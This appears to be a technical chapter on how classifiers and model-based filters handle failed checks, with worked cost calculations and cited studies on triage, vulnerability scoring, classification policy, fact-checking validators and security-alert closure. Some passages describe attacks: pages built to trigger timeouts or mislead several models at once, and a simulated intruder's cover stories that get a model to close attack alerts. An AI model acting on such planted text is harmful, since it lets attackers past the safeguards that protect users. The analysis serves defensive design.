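In the example with equal failure rates, the lenient fallback had the lower loss, at 1,000B compared with 1,980B. That calculation leaves out deliberate failures, which attackers would cause if a timeout got their pages admitted.

Attackers can reverse this result by raising the failure rate of harmful items from only 2% to 4%. With 1,980 harmless failures and M = 50B, blocking has the lower total loss once 40 harmful items fail. If all 1,000 harmful items failed, p would be 34%, and the lenient fallback would result in a loss of 50,000B.

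Past data cannot predict this change. Elkan proves a formula for updating p when the base rate changes, but it assumes that the characteristics of harmful and harmless items stay the same. An attacker who learns to cause timeouts changes the characteristics of the harmful items.

Under a severe fallback, the filter blocks any page that times out, so attackers have no reason to cause timeouts. Harmful pages then time out only by chance, which is the only reason p is about 1% in the logs. Applying the cost rule to that p seems to favor the lenient label, but an operator who switched to it would give attackers a reason to cause timeouts again.

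A fair comparison uses the p that each policy would produce. In this example, the expected loss is about 1,980B a day from blocking and between 1,000B and 50,000B from admitting, depending on how many attackers respond. The upper part of that range is more realistic if anyone who writes a web page can cause the failure with little effort. The lower part is realistic for failures that a page's owner cannot influence, such as a power outage at the model's provider.

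However, a severe fallback lets an attacker disrupt the company by overloading the filter. If the overload makes 20% of harmless requests fail, it causes 19,800 false blocks in a day, equivalent to 396 missed harms at M = 50B. Switching to a lenient fallback during the overload would let the attacker choose when phishing pages get through. A better response is to have code admit the domains in the company's register without calling the model and block the rest until the service recovers.

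An operator can also monitor traffic for changes in p. Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten campaigns, each with a category of harm absent from their probes' training data, and gradually raised each campaign's share of the traffic. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but by then the campaign made up 11.5% of the traffic in the median run. In the phishing example, harmful items are 1% of traffic, and 20 extra failures a day would reverse the decision. Such a monitor would probably raise the alarm too late, although a slower increase might have triggered it at a lower share.

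### More than two levels

Some systems have several severity levels. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) sorts patients' messages into four: self-care, schedule a visit, urgent review by a clinician, and emergency referral. If a verdict fails a check, the program could assign the highest level, raise the model's label by one level, or assign the highest level that the evidence doesn't rule out. Written rules for handling doubt in medicine and government prescribe similar options, usually without calculating probabilities.

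The cost rule extends to this case. Suppose the model's rejected label is "schedule a visit", and the true level is self-care with a probability of 30%, a visit with 55%, urgent review with 14% and emergency with 1%. Let each level too high cost 1 and each level too low cost 10. The expected costs are:

| Assigned level | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 8.60 |
| Schedule a visit | 1.90 |
| Urgent review | 1.25 |
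| Emergency | 2.14 |

Raising the label by one level is the best fallback. Sending everyone in this group to the emergency department would be worse than keeping the rejected label, because 85% of them need no more than an ordinary visit.

When the penalty grows by the same amount with each level of error, as it does here, the program can find the best label by raising it until the probability that the true level is higher is at most B/(B+M). B and M are now the penalties for being one level too high and one level too low. In the example this threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The patient has a 15% chance of needing more than an ordinary visit, so the program moves up to urgent review. The chance of needing more than urgent review is 1%, so it stops there.

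Always raising the label one level requires no probabilities, but it doesn't fully correct larger errors. *ELICITED* (2026) tested models on emergency triage with a five-level index in which 1 is the most urgent. An error counted as severe if the model assigned level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. Raising that label one level would still leave the patient at level 3 or 4. For most of the models with enough severe errors to compare, confidence was about as high on those errors as on correct answers, or higher. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident on severe errors, so for them, low confidence could be a reason to raise the label further.

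To find the highest level not ruled out, a designer can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible labels. *SAFER* (2025) describes a common version for a system that gives each label a probability:

1. Collect items with known true labels. Give each a score of one minus the probability that the system assigned to the true label.
2. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores, and take as a cut-off the score that a share of about 1 − α do not exceed.
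3. For a new item, keep every label whose own score, one minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

With 199 items and α = 5%, the cut-off is the 190th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 8%. For the patient above, the set runs from self-care to urgent review, so the fallback label is urgent review.

The set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α if the known items and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have arrived in any order. The guarantee for the fallback label follows directly:

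```
If the true label is in the set, the set's highest label
is at least as severe as the true label. Therefore:

P(highest label ≥ true label) ≥ P(true label in set) ≥ 1 − α
```

With α = 5%, the fallback label is too lenient for at most 5% of items. The actual share may be smaller, because the highest label in the set can be severe enough even if the set doesn't include the true label.

The guarantee is an average over all items, but the fallback applies only to those that failed a check. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of injuries in road crashes, explains why a guarantee for each case is impractical. For such a guarantee to hold under every possible distribution of data, the method would have to include each label at least 1 − α of the time for almost every case, which would make the label sets nearly useless.

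In the earlier example, only 2.1% of items failed a check. A method that covers the true label for 95% of all items could miss it for every item that needs a fallback label, so the designer should calibrate on items that failed the same checks. *CHOIR* notes that the basic method can return an empty set. The program needs a rule for that case, such as assigning the highest level.

Attacks break the guarantee more fundamentally because they violate exchangeability. *Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (2024), which develops the method for ordered labels, states its guarantee on the same condition. An attacker can try different wordings until the system gives the true label a probability of 1%, then send that wording a thousand times, so his items are not a random sample from the pool that the designer used. With the cut-off above, the set would omit the true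 label every time. Assigning the highest level after every failure requires no assumption about where the items come from.

Coverage also treats a miss by one level the same as a miss by three. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) instead defines a loss based on how serious it is to predict one label when another is true, and chooses the cut-off to control that loss. This is closer to what a fallback rule needs, although someone still has to decide how serious each mistake is.

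### The severe label or "unresolved"

A program that blocks a page after a timeout has no evidence that the page is phishing. If it writes "phishing" in the log, the false label may later put an honest company's domain on a blocklist or enter the training data for the next model. The program can keep the action separate from the finding:

```
{
  "model_label": null,
  "status": "unresolved",
  "reason": "timeout",
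  "action": "block"
}
```

The employee is still blocked, but the record no longer contains an unchecked claim. The operator can also estimate p for each kind of failure once someone has established which pages were harmful.

The label "unresolved" helps the employee only if someone later decides the case. At five minutes each, the 2,080 daily failures in the example would take 173 hours a day to review. Review is easy when there are few failures. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of whether models refuse harmful requests in Somali, the judge model declined to assess 34 of 800 responses, and a person labelled them instead.

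Models themselves often choose the severe label when they should leave a case unresolved. Han, Young and colleagues (2026), in *PSEBench*, tested 15 models on hospital incidents, using Minnesota's list of 29 kinds of event that hospitals must report. A model could answer "reportable", "non-reportable" or "uncertain". In 257 of the 5,074 cases, the facts were complete but the policy was silent or contradicted itself, so the right answer was to send the case to a person. Two patient-safety experts reviewed 30 of these cases and agreed that all were ambiguous. The table shows what some of the models did with the 257 cases:

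| Model | Answered "uncertain" | Answered "reportable" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5 | 7.8% | 72.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.0% | 98.4% |

GPT-5's overall accuracy of 90.2% hides this weakness, because ambiguous cases were only 5% of the test.

Han and colleagues warn that such over-reporting would overwhelm safety managers with false alarms. The 257 ambiguous cases can't establish this, because neither "reportable" nor "non-reportable" is correct for them. It may be true of the weaker models, but GPT-5 was right 97.0% of the time on cases with complete facts and a clear policy. They also generated the ambiguous cases from 11 templates, so the test doesn't show how often such cases occur in a hospital.

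If a missing report does much more harm than an unnecessary one, weighing those harms may favour "reportable" for an ambiguous case. But that label would hide the gap in the policy from the people who could close it, and the same gap would keep producing doubtful reports. A validator therefore can't rely on the model to flag uncertain answers. The program should set the "unresolved" status when a check fails.

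*PSEBench* also separates doubt about the rules from missing facts. In another 1,362 cases, the report left out a decisive fact, and the model could ask for it before answering. GPT-5.5 asked no questions in 16.0% of these cases and MedGemma asked none in 99.7%. A phishing filter can make the same distinction. The program can repeat a failed register lookup, but another lookup won't help if the page belongs to a training exercise that the company's policy doesn't mention. That page should stay blocked and unresolved until the person responsible for the policy decides.

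## How established classification schemes treat doubt

Ambulance services, software security analysts and governments have long had written rules for cases they can't yet classify. Decades of results are available for some of these rules.

### Trauma triage

An ambulance crew has to decide quickly whether an injured person needs a trauma centre, a hospital equipped for the most severe injuries. Undertriage is sending a seriously injured patient elsewhere, which corresponds to a missed harm. Overtriage is sending a patient with minor injuries to the trauma centre, which corresponds to a false block.

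The American College of Surgeons has a goal of 5% for undertriage and recommended keeping overtriage below 50%, according to Cohen, Fullerton and colleagues (2014) in *Trauma System Overtriage*. The scheme thus heavily favours the more severe label but still limits overtriage.

The second limit depends on how overtriage is defined, and Cohen and colleagues measured it at their own centre under six definitions. If it is the share of trauma-team call-outs that prove unnecessary, a 50% limit allows one unnecessary call-out for every necessary one. PolicyGuard's checker would meet both limits on its own test data, but it would fail the second if only 1% of prompts were sensitive, because most of the prompts it blocked would then be harmless.

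Measured undertriage has been far above the goal. Researchers at Nationwide Children's Hospital found that 34% of major trauma patients in the United States were undertriaged, and that more than 40% of those patients had a traumatic brain injury. If an operator finds that missed harms similarly cluster in one category, they can tighten the checks for that category alone.

Not every missed case is serious, however. AAST, an association of trauma surgeons, describes a centre with an undertriage rate of 16%. Only 14% of its undertriaged patients were at high risk, meaning they needed emergency surgery or a procedure to stop internal bleeding, or died in hospital. If the 16% is a share of all major trauma patients, the high-risk misses were about 2% of that group. The standard definition counts every patient with an Injury Severity Score of at least 16, which doctors calculate after the crew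 has made its decision. A phishing filter's operator could similarly report all phishing pages that the filter admitted and, separately, those on which an employee entered a password.

Hospitals can tolerate a high rate of overtriage partly because doctors soon examine the patient and send the trauma team away if it isn't needed. Nobody reviews a wrongly blocked page unless the operator arranges it, so a 50% limit would be too generous for most filters.

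### Vulnerability scores with missing data

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software from 0 to 10, and companies use the scores to decide what to repair first. Version 4.0 has a field for exploit maturity, which records how far attackers have got in using a flaw. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* lists its four values:

- *Attacked*: someone has reported attacks, or tools that simplify them are available.
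- *Proof-of-Concept*: code demonstrating an attack is public, but there are no known attacks or such tools.
- *Unreported*: neither of the above applies.
- *Not Defined*: the analyst has not supplied a value.

In CVSS 4.0, the Exploit Maturity metric defaults to Not Defined, which the scoring formula treats as Attacked. The docs.rs documentation for the software library *cvss 2.2.0* quotes the reason, which is to assume the worst case when reliable threat information is unavailable. A flaw whose exploitation nobody has assessed therefore scores the same as an otherwise identical flaw that attackers are already using. Later information about exploits can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

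NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, applies a similar rule to missing technical details. If a vendor announces a flaw but withholds details needed to score it, the analysts assume the worst. This may encourage disclosure, because a vendor who considers the score too high can publish the details. A fail-closed filter gives the owner of a legitimate page a similar incentive only if the owner learns of the block and can respond to it.

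The default is wrong for most flaws. According to the security site anpa1200, the median published vulnerability has a predicted chance of exploitation within 30 days of well below 5% under EPSS, a separate forecasting system. Treating all flaws as under attack inflates their scores and makes the field useless for setting priorities, because nearly every flaw receives the same value.

CVSS labels each score with the kinds of information behind it, so readers can tell what rests on defaults. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the name of a score includes a T only if someone supplied threat information and an E only if someone supplied information about the user's own environment. A 9.0 marked CVSS-B uses the basic facts about the flaw and defaults for everything else, whereas a 9.0 marked CVSS-BT also uses evidence about attacks. The guide warns against using the basic score alone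 because it measures severity, not risk.

The phishing filter's inspection record could serve the same purpose for blocked pages. Reviewers could then start with pages the filter blocked without examining the form or looking up the domain.

### Government secrecy

The United States classifies sensitive information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much its disclosure could damage national security. Presidents set the rules by executive order and have changed the one for doubtful cases four times since 1978. Kosar (2009), in *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, traces the later changes for Congress:

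| Order | Doubt about whether to classify | Doubt about the level |
|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1978 | Do not classify | Use the less restrictive level |
| Reagan, 1982 | Protect the information until an official decides, within 30 days | Use the higher level until an official decides, within 30 days |
| Clinton, 1995 | Do not classify | Use the lower level |
| Bush, 2003 | No rule | No rule |
| Obama, 2009 | Do not classify | Use the lower level |

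When the classification level was in doubt, the Reagan order, EO 12356, applied the higher level only while a decision was pending, according to the text reprinted in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). This supports Schroeder, a Justice Department lawyer, who argued in *An Overview of Executive Order 12356* (1982) that the order only protected information until someone could resolve the doubt. He quoted the oversight office's summary of the rule, "when in doubt, find out," and rejected the reading that Kosar later gave, that the order directed officials to err on the side of classification.

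Schroeder argued that disclosure can't be undone, while the rule would only briefly delay the release of harmless information. PolicyGuard's written rule justifies its block with much the same reasoning but has no 30-day limit.

#### Over-classification

In 1985, three years after Reagan's order, a Defense Department commission concluded that too much information appeared to be classified, much of it at too high a level. Auditors later identified more than $350 million in direct costs for 1992. With the Cold War over, Clinton ordered a review in 1993, and his 1995 order reversed both rules.

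Nobody knew how much needless secrecy there was. *Rethinking Classification*, a 1997 report by the Moynihan Commission, which Congress had set up, collected widely differing estimates. The government's oversight office thought that 1% to 10% of classified documents didn't need protection. Staff of two House subcommittees had proposed a system under which about 90% would no longer qualify, and the Defense Department had denied in a paper that needless classification explained the amount of secret material. The Washington Times (2004) reported that a senior Pentagon official put the needless share at "50-50" and blamed people's tendency to err on the side of caution.

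The commission's examples show how the excess arose. One intelligence agency classified a memo about a family visiting day because the person who signed it was working under cover, though removing the name would have made it harmless. Another agency classified a whole meeting agenda because of one word.

Excessive secrecy has also caused the kind of harm that secrecy is meant to prevent. Goitein (2023), in *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, reminded senators that the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, had found that over-classification made it harder for agencies to share information and piece together warnings. A severe label can therefore cause people to miss other threats. For example, if a filter blocks a security company's warning about a new scam, employees may be more likely to fall for the scam.

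#### How much the default rule contributed

Over-classification was reported both before the 1982 rule and after the later orders, so the history doesn't support blaming the rule or crediting the orders with a cure. Goitein lists official complaints going back to 1956. A 1970 task force thought that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could fall by as much as 90%. Under Carter's order, which resolved doubt towards openness, classification activity rose by about 10% in a year, largely because of the hostage crisis in Iran, according to the oversight director whom Schroeder quotes. In 2023, after 13 years of Obama's lenient rules, Goitein still described massive over-classification.

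She attributes the problem mainly to broad discretion and one-sided incentives. Officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, but she testified that nobody had ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much. Classifying everything also takes less time than considering each document. These incentives encouraged officials to classify regardless of the rule for doubtful cases.

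The rule also governs few decisions directly. The Moynihan Commission found that 94% of classification actions were "derivative", meaning that someone carried over a label from earlier material or applied a written guide. In 2017 the government recorded more than 50,000 original decisions and nearly 50 million derivative ones. A filter's false block can spread similarly if other programs copy it into their blocklists, so each copy should include the reason for the block and an expiry date.

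The 1982 order's requirement that information meeting the criteria "shall be classified" may have mattered as much as its rule on doubt. Clinton's order uses "may" instead. The commission thought the earlier wording encouraged officials to classify everything in a listed category without considering whether damage was likely. A validator's designer makes the same mistake by treating every unsupported citation as evidence that a page is harmful.

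The history is a strong reason not to make a filter's severe label permanent, but a weaker reason not to use that label at all. Changing the default will achieve little if the engineers hear about every phishing page the filter admits but never about the suppliers it blocks. The operator has to measure false blocks and make somebody responsible for them.

#### Temporary protection

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) kept a temporary default to the more severe treatment in one situation. If an employee without authority to classify produces information that seems to need classification, the employee must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. An official who has that authority but still has significant doubt must choose the lower level or leave the information unclassified.

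A validator is like an employee without classification authority. It can detect a missing citation, but it usually can't determine whether the page is phishing. It can block the page and pass the case to a person or to a check with better evidence. If doubt remains after that review, the cost rule should decide the final label, because a stolen password and an unnecessarily secret memo do different amounts of harm.

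Thirty days would be far too long for an employee waiting to open a page, and a deadline only helps if something happens when it passes. Since 1995, executive orders have required documents to be declassified automatically after 25 years, but Goitein reports that agencies insist on reviewing them first and have built up a huge backlog. The filter's code should therefore act when a temporary block expires, perhaps by rerunning the checks and alerting a named person if they still fail.

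### Voting between redundant detectors

Safety shutdown systems handle doubt by using several sensors. In a chemical plant, for example, any one pressure sensor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, so the designer installs more than one and chooses how many must agree before the plant shuts down.

The same arithmetic applies to a filter that consults several models. Suppose each detector misses 10% of harmful items and falsely alarms on 2% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

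```
Block if either of two detectors alarms
  misses:        0.10 × 0.10                  = 1%
  false alarms:  1 − 0.98 × 0.98              = 3.96%

Block if at least two of three detectors alarm
  misses:        3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³     = 2.8%
  false alarms:  3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³     = 0.12%
```

Blocking when either of two detectors raises an alarm produces a tenth as many misses as a single detector, but nearly twice as many false alarms. Blocking only when at least two of three detectors raise an alarm reduces both kinds of error, but requires running a third detector.

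The designer also has to decide how to count a detector that gives no answer. If one of the three models times out and the program counts the timeout as an alarm, one more alarm blocks the page, and the rates become 1% for misses and 3.96% for false alarms. If the program counts it as no alarm, both remaining models must raise an alarm to block the page, so misses rise to 19% and false alarms fall to 0.04%. Counting the timeout as an alarm is a mild form of failing closed, because a single timeout never blocks a page on its own. It offers little protection if all three models run on the same service and fail together.

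#### Models make the same mistakes

These results depend on independent errors, but language models' errors are strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77.

Some of that correlation comes from the questions, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the study cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so the questions probably don't explain all of it.

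To illustrate the effect on voting, suppose that for 77% of items the detectors all behave as copies of one detector, and that their errors are independent for the rest. This produces a correlation of 0.77 between any two detectors:

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
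| Either of two | 1% | 7.9% | 3.96% | 2.5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.12% | 1.6% |

A second detector now prevents only about a fifth of the misses. It also adds fewer false alarms, because the two models often raise the same ones. Under the two-of-three rule, a filter that checks 9,900 legitimate pages would wrongly block about 155 of them instead of 12. A single detector would wrongly block 198, so running three models would bring a modest gain.

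Forecasting errors may not predict how models err on phishing pages, so an operator should measure the overlap on those pages. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable measure, which is the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong. With only two labels, two wrong models always agree, so the operator only needs to count how often both miss the same phishing page. The share would be about 5% for the independent detectors in the example and 66% for the correlated ones.

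Adding many models doesn't remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The study attributes the gap to correlated errors, though giving weaker models an equal vote could also lower the vote's accuracy.

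At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a program can't identify which one. A filter could block a page whenever any of 15 models flagged it, but if each model independently flagged 2% of legitimate pages, the filter would block 26% of them.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer, which had no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the data set.

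An attacker can increase the overlap in models' errors by planting text that deceives several models at once. In Koide and colleagues' phishing test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast often failed on pages with false explanations when given the simplest prompt. If their failure rates refer to the same pages, the two models must have failed together on at least 55.6% of them, and a filter that blocked a page when either model returned "phishing" would have stopped fewer than half.

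A second detector is more valuable if it relies on different evidence. Code that checks where the form sends passwords doesn't read the page's explanation, so a false claim about a training course can't influence it. The page's owner could still evade that check, but would need a separate trick for each detector.

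## What the checks gain and cost in measured systems

Like a second detector, a new check in a validator corrects some outcomes and spoils others. To count them, the program has to save each verdict twice, as the model returned it and as the validator left it. Someone then establishes the right label and compares it with both. A verdict that the validator replaced is called a conversion:

| Model's verdict | Final label | Conversion |
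|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | harmful |
| wrong | right | beneficial |
| wrong | wrong | neutral |

When a check replaces verdicts with the more severe label, the net change in correct verdicts is the number of wrong verdicts it corrects minus the number of correct verdicts it makes wrong. An operator who only wants to measure this net change therefore needs to label only the items whose verdicts the check changed.

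Neutral conversions require at least three labels. In a filter whose only labels are "block" and "admit", with "block" as the fallback, every harmful conversion is a false block, and every beneficial one blocks a harmful input that would have been admitted.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that abstains when a check fails. They counted operational failures separately from abstentions, because a crash is not a judgement that the evidence is insufficient. In their main test, one of five failures occurred on a claim for which abstaining was the right answer, so counting failures as abstentions would have scored that crash as correct.

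The verdicts saved before and after validation should come from the same reply. Rerunning one system with identical requests changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims, and 11 of those changes made a wrong answer right or a right one wrong. The validation rules did the same on 15 claims. Comparing a run with the rules to a separate run without them would have mixed the effect of the rules with the variation between runs.

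### A fact-checker with four rules

The system retrieves up to eight passages for a claim and asks a judge model whether they support it, refute it, conflict with each other, or contain too little information. The 293 claims came from FEVER, its adversarially written successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The judge was Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters.

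In the main test, the system searched only evidence that the datasets' annotators had selected. The judge received all the selected evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so missing evidence explains few of the errors.

The judge also gave each passage a stance (supporting or refuting, for example) and a confidence. The program then applied four rules:

1. *Stance alignment.* A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage to which the judge gave the same stance, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
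2. *Coverage.* For a "supported" verdict, the judge must report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
3. *Conflict declaration.* If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
4. *Attribution review.* If the claim contains a reporting expression such as "said" or "according to", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who said what and when.

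The first three rules compare parts of the judge's reply with one another, so they test its consistency more than its grounding. A verdict that failed any rule became "not enough information".

| Rule | Conversions | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
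| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. It rose by one on FEVER, stayed the same on FEVER 2.0, and fell from 71 to 65 out of 100 on AVeriTeC. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66 on AVeriTeC, though it would have got every claim in the other three classes wrong.

The verdicts the rules rejected were less accurate than average. Before validation, the judge was right on about three-quarters of all claims, but on only 10 of the 24 whose verdicts were rejected. The attribution review was the exception, with seven of its ten rejected verdicts right, about as many as random selection would give.

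Much of the problem is that the program starts this review whenever it finds a word from a list. The list includes "states", so the program reviewed a claim that 35% of revenue goes to states in Nigeria. Another claim was that officials had declared the first coronavirus case in a Wisconsin county as of a certain date. The review rejected the judge's correct "refuted" verdict, even though a passage reported no confirmed cases on that date.

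The review also accepts only an explicit denial as refuting an attribution, so it rejected refutations that relied on the claim having come from a satirical site. Pavlíček and colleagues concede that the word list could fairly be called a defect. They found it only because they had saved the judge's verdict from before the review. Thirty-three claims ended as "not enough information" although the judge had complete evidence for a definite answer. The judge had abstained on 15 of them and the rules had overturned its verdict on the other 18, but in the final scores all 33 looked like the result of an overcautious judge.

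The loss also occurred in a harder setting, where the system had to search about 21 million Wikipedia passages and large archives of web pages. The rules made 37 conversions there, of which 20 were harmful, 6 beneficial and 11 neutral.

### The same conversions under other costs

Accuracy weights all wrong labels equally, and the fallback here is to abstain rather than assign a severe label. The net loss of five verdicts therefore can't be assumed to apply to a filter that blocks.

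Suppose a platform publishes a claim only if the system labels it "supported". That is then the lenient label, and any other label holds the claim back. Pavlíček and colleagues list enough of the converted claims individually to recount the main test on this basis:

- In eight of the ten harmful conversions, the judge had correctly answered "refuted". The platform would hold these claims back with or without the rules.
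- In the other two, the judge had correctly answered "supported", so the rules cause two false blocks.
- In five neutral conversions, the judge had answered "supported" for a claim that the evidence refutes. The rules stop all five.

None of the remaining conversions blocks a claim that should appear. The rules prevent at least five missed harms and cause two false blocks, a net gain even if both mistakes are equally bad. If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a false block, the ratio used earlier, the net gain is equivalent to avoiding at least 248 false blocks.

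A service that shows the verdict to readers needs a different calculation, because "refuted" and "not enough information" tell a reader different things. Let a needless abstention cost 1 and a wrong "supported" or "refuted" cost k:

```
10 correct verdicts become needless abstentions:   cost  10
 7 wrong verdicts become needless abstentions:     save  7 × (k − 1)
 2 wrong verdicts become correct abstentions:      save  2 × k

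The rules pay if  9k − 7 > 10,  or  k > 1.9
```

The calculation leaves out the conflict rule, which did no harm. If a wrong answer is at least twice as bad as a needless abstention, the rules were worth having in this test despite the lower accuracy. Both recounts depend on only a few claims, and reclassifying two or three would noticeably change the break-even point. Only totals are available for the larger evidence stores and the comparison of judges below, so the same recount isn't possible there.

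### Ten judges and one set of rules

In a separate test, ten judge models read identical passages for each claim. This test used an earlier prompt and omitted the attribution review. The remaining three rules made 114 conversions, of which 57 were harmful, 22 beneficial and 35 neutral. Seven judges lost correct verdicts, two gained and one broke even. Five of them show the range:

| Judge | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral | Net change |
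|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2 | 6 | 9 | +4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2 | 5 | 4 | +3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 8 | 1 | 2 | −7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 17 | 2 | 4 | −15 |

Muse Glimmer often returned "supported" but rated the evidence as covering less of the claim than the coverage rule required. That rule, which never fired in the main test, converted 15 of the model's verdicts. The number of verdicts a rule converts thus depends on how reliably the model fills in the field that the rule reads. An operator who replaces the model should count conversions again, even if the new model is larger.

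### When the label contradicts the reasoning

One FEVER claim says that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge found a passage saying that the holiday honours those contributions, marked it as refuting the claim and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The stance alignment check detected the contradiction, but the fallback label was also wrong, because the evidence was sufficient to refute the claim.

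This happened five times in the main test, and the reasoning was right each time. If the program had taken the verdict from the stances instead of rejecting it, five neutral conversions would have become beneficial, enough to cancel the whole net loss.

The case for repair is weaker for models other than Qwen. Across the ten judges, 27 conversions involved a label that contradicted every passage the judge had assessed with confidence. The judge's stances on the passages implied the right label in 19 of these, including all 14 from the three Qwen models but only 5 of the 13 from the other judges. On this evidence, repair is a good rule for Qwen, but for the other judges it would have produced the wrong label more often than the right one.

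For a filter, the direction of the repair matters more. If the verdict is "legitimate" but every cited item points to phishing, the filter blocks the page whether it rejects the verdict or repairs it. A repair from "phishing" to "legitimate" would admit the page, so it still needs independent evidence.

Pavlíček and colleagues do not recommend removing validation, since a verdict without a supporting passage is of little use to a reader even when correct. They ask developers to report a validator's error rate as they would for any other component. The rates they report may not hold for new claims, because they used the same 293 claims while developing the system. None of the text was written to mislead a retrieval system, so the test doesn't measure how many manipulated verdicts the rules would stop.

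### Limiting when a model may close an alert

A validator can also restrict what a verdict may do without examining the reasons for it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this on security alerts in a simulated company with 200 employees and 26 types of attack. Conventional software combined weak signals about a person or device into a risk score and raised an alert when the score was high enough. A model then read the alert and up to 25 of the underlying events, and returned a verdict, its confidence in that verdict, and the identifiers of the events it relied on.

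Without the policy, a "benign" verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closed the alert. The policy raised that threshold to 0.9 and also kept the alert open if the alert's risk score was 0.9 or higher. Open alerts go to an analyst, so the policy's fallback is human review.

| Who closes alerts | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks left with no alert | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | none | 32.7 |
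| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 2.7 |
| Flash-lite with the policy | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 without the policy | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 3.3 |

The second column counts alerts and the third counts attacks, because one attack can raise several alerts and an analyst needs only one of them. Canale argues that the number of attacks left with no alert matters most. The policy kept open 14 attack alerts that flash-lite had closed and recovered 6 of the 17 attacks left with no alert, but it also added 4.6 false alerts a day.

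His figures for the day and a half he scored imply that the policy reversed 21 closures, which helped in 14 cases and did harm in 7. Only a third of the reversed closures had been right, compared with 56% of all Flash-lite's closures, so the policy picked out bad closures better than chance.

Seven needless reviews for six recovered attacks is a very good ratio, but the simulation contained about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of this size would face. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and false alerts just as common, analysts would do about 117 needless reviews for each recovered attack. Many companies with enough analysts would still accept that.

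Looking up the cited event identifiers is the easiest grounding check to automate, but it would have rejected none of the 31 wrong closures, because every event the model cited was in the evidence. The model misjudged what those events meant. A test of whether the events support "benign" might catch some of these errors, but it would need another judgement of the same kind.

Half of the policy relies on the confidence score the model outputs, which training can make useless. Canale trained a small model on answers that always gave a confidence of 0.9, and the model then output 0.9 every time, so every answer met the confidence requirement. Only the limit on risk still protected any alerts.

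#### An attacker who tries again

In another test, a second model played an intruder who could write text into fields such as a program's command line or the justification for a request. The intruder saw only the verdict and could try again. Without the intruder's text, Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks. The intruder got it to close 56% of the rest within eight attempts, or 30% when the policy applied. Gemini 4 closed far fewer attacks without the intruder's text, and the intruder got it to close 17% of the rest within four attempts, or 8% when the policy applied.

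The successful texts were cover stories, such as a note that the operations team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix. The policy roughly halved the attacker's success in both cases, but it could not prevent the remaining attacks because a good cover story can raise the model's confidence as well as change its label.

#### The policy in a complete pipeline

Canale then put the policy into a pipeline with better detection. Alerts with a high risk score or a rare, severe signal went to analysts whatever the model answered. Over three simulated periods, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those detections depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4's verdicts removed none of those 25, and false alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

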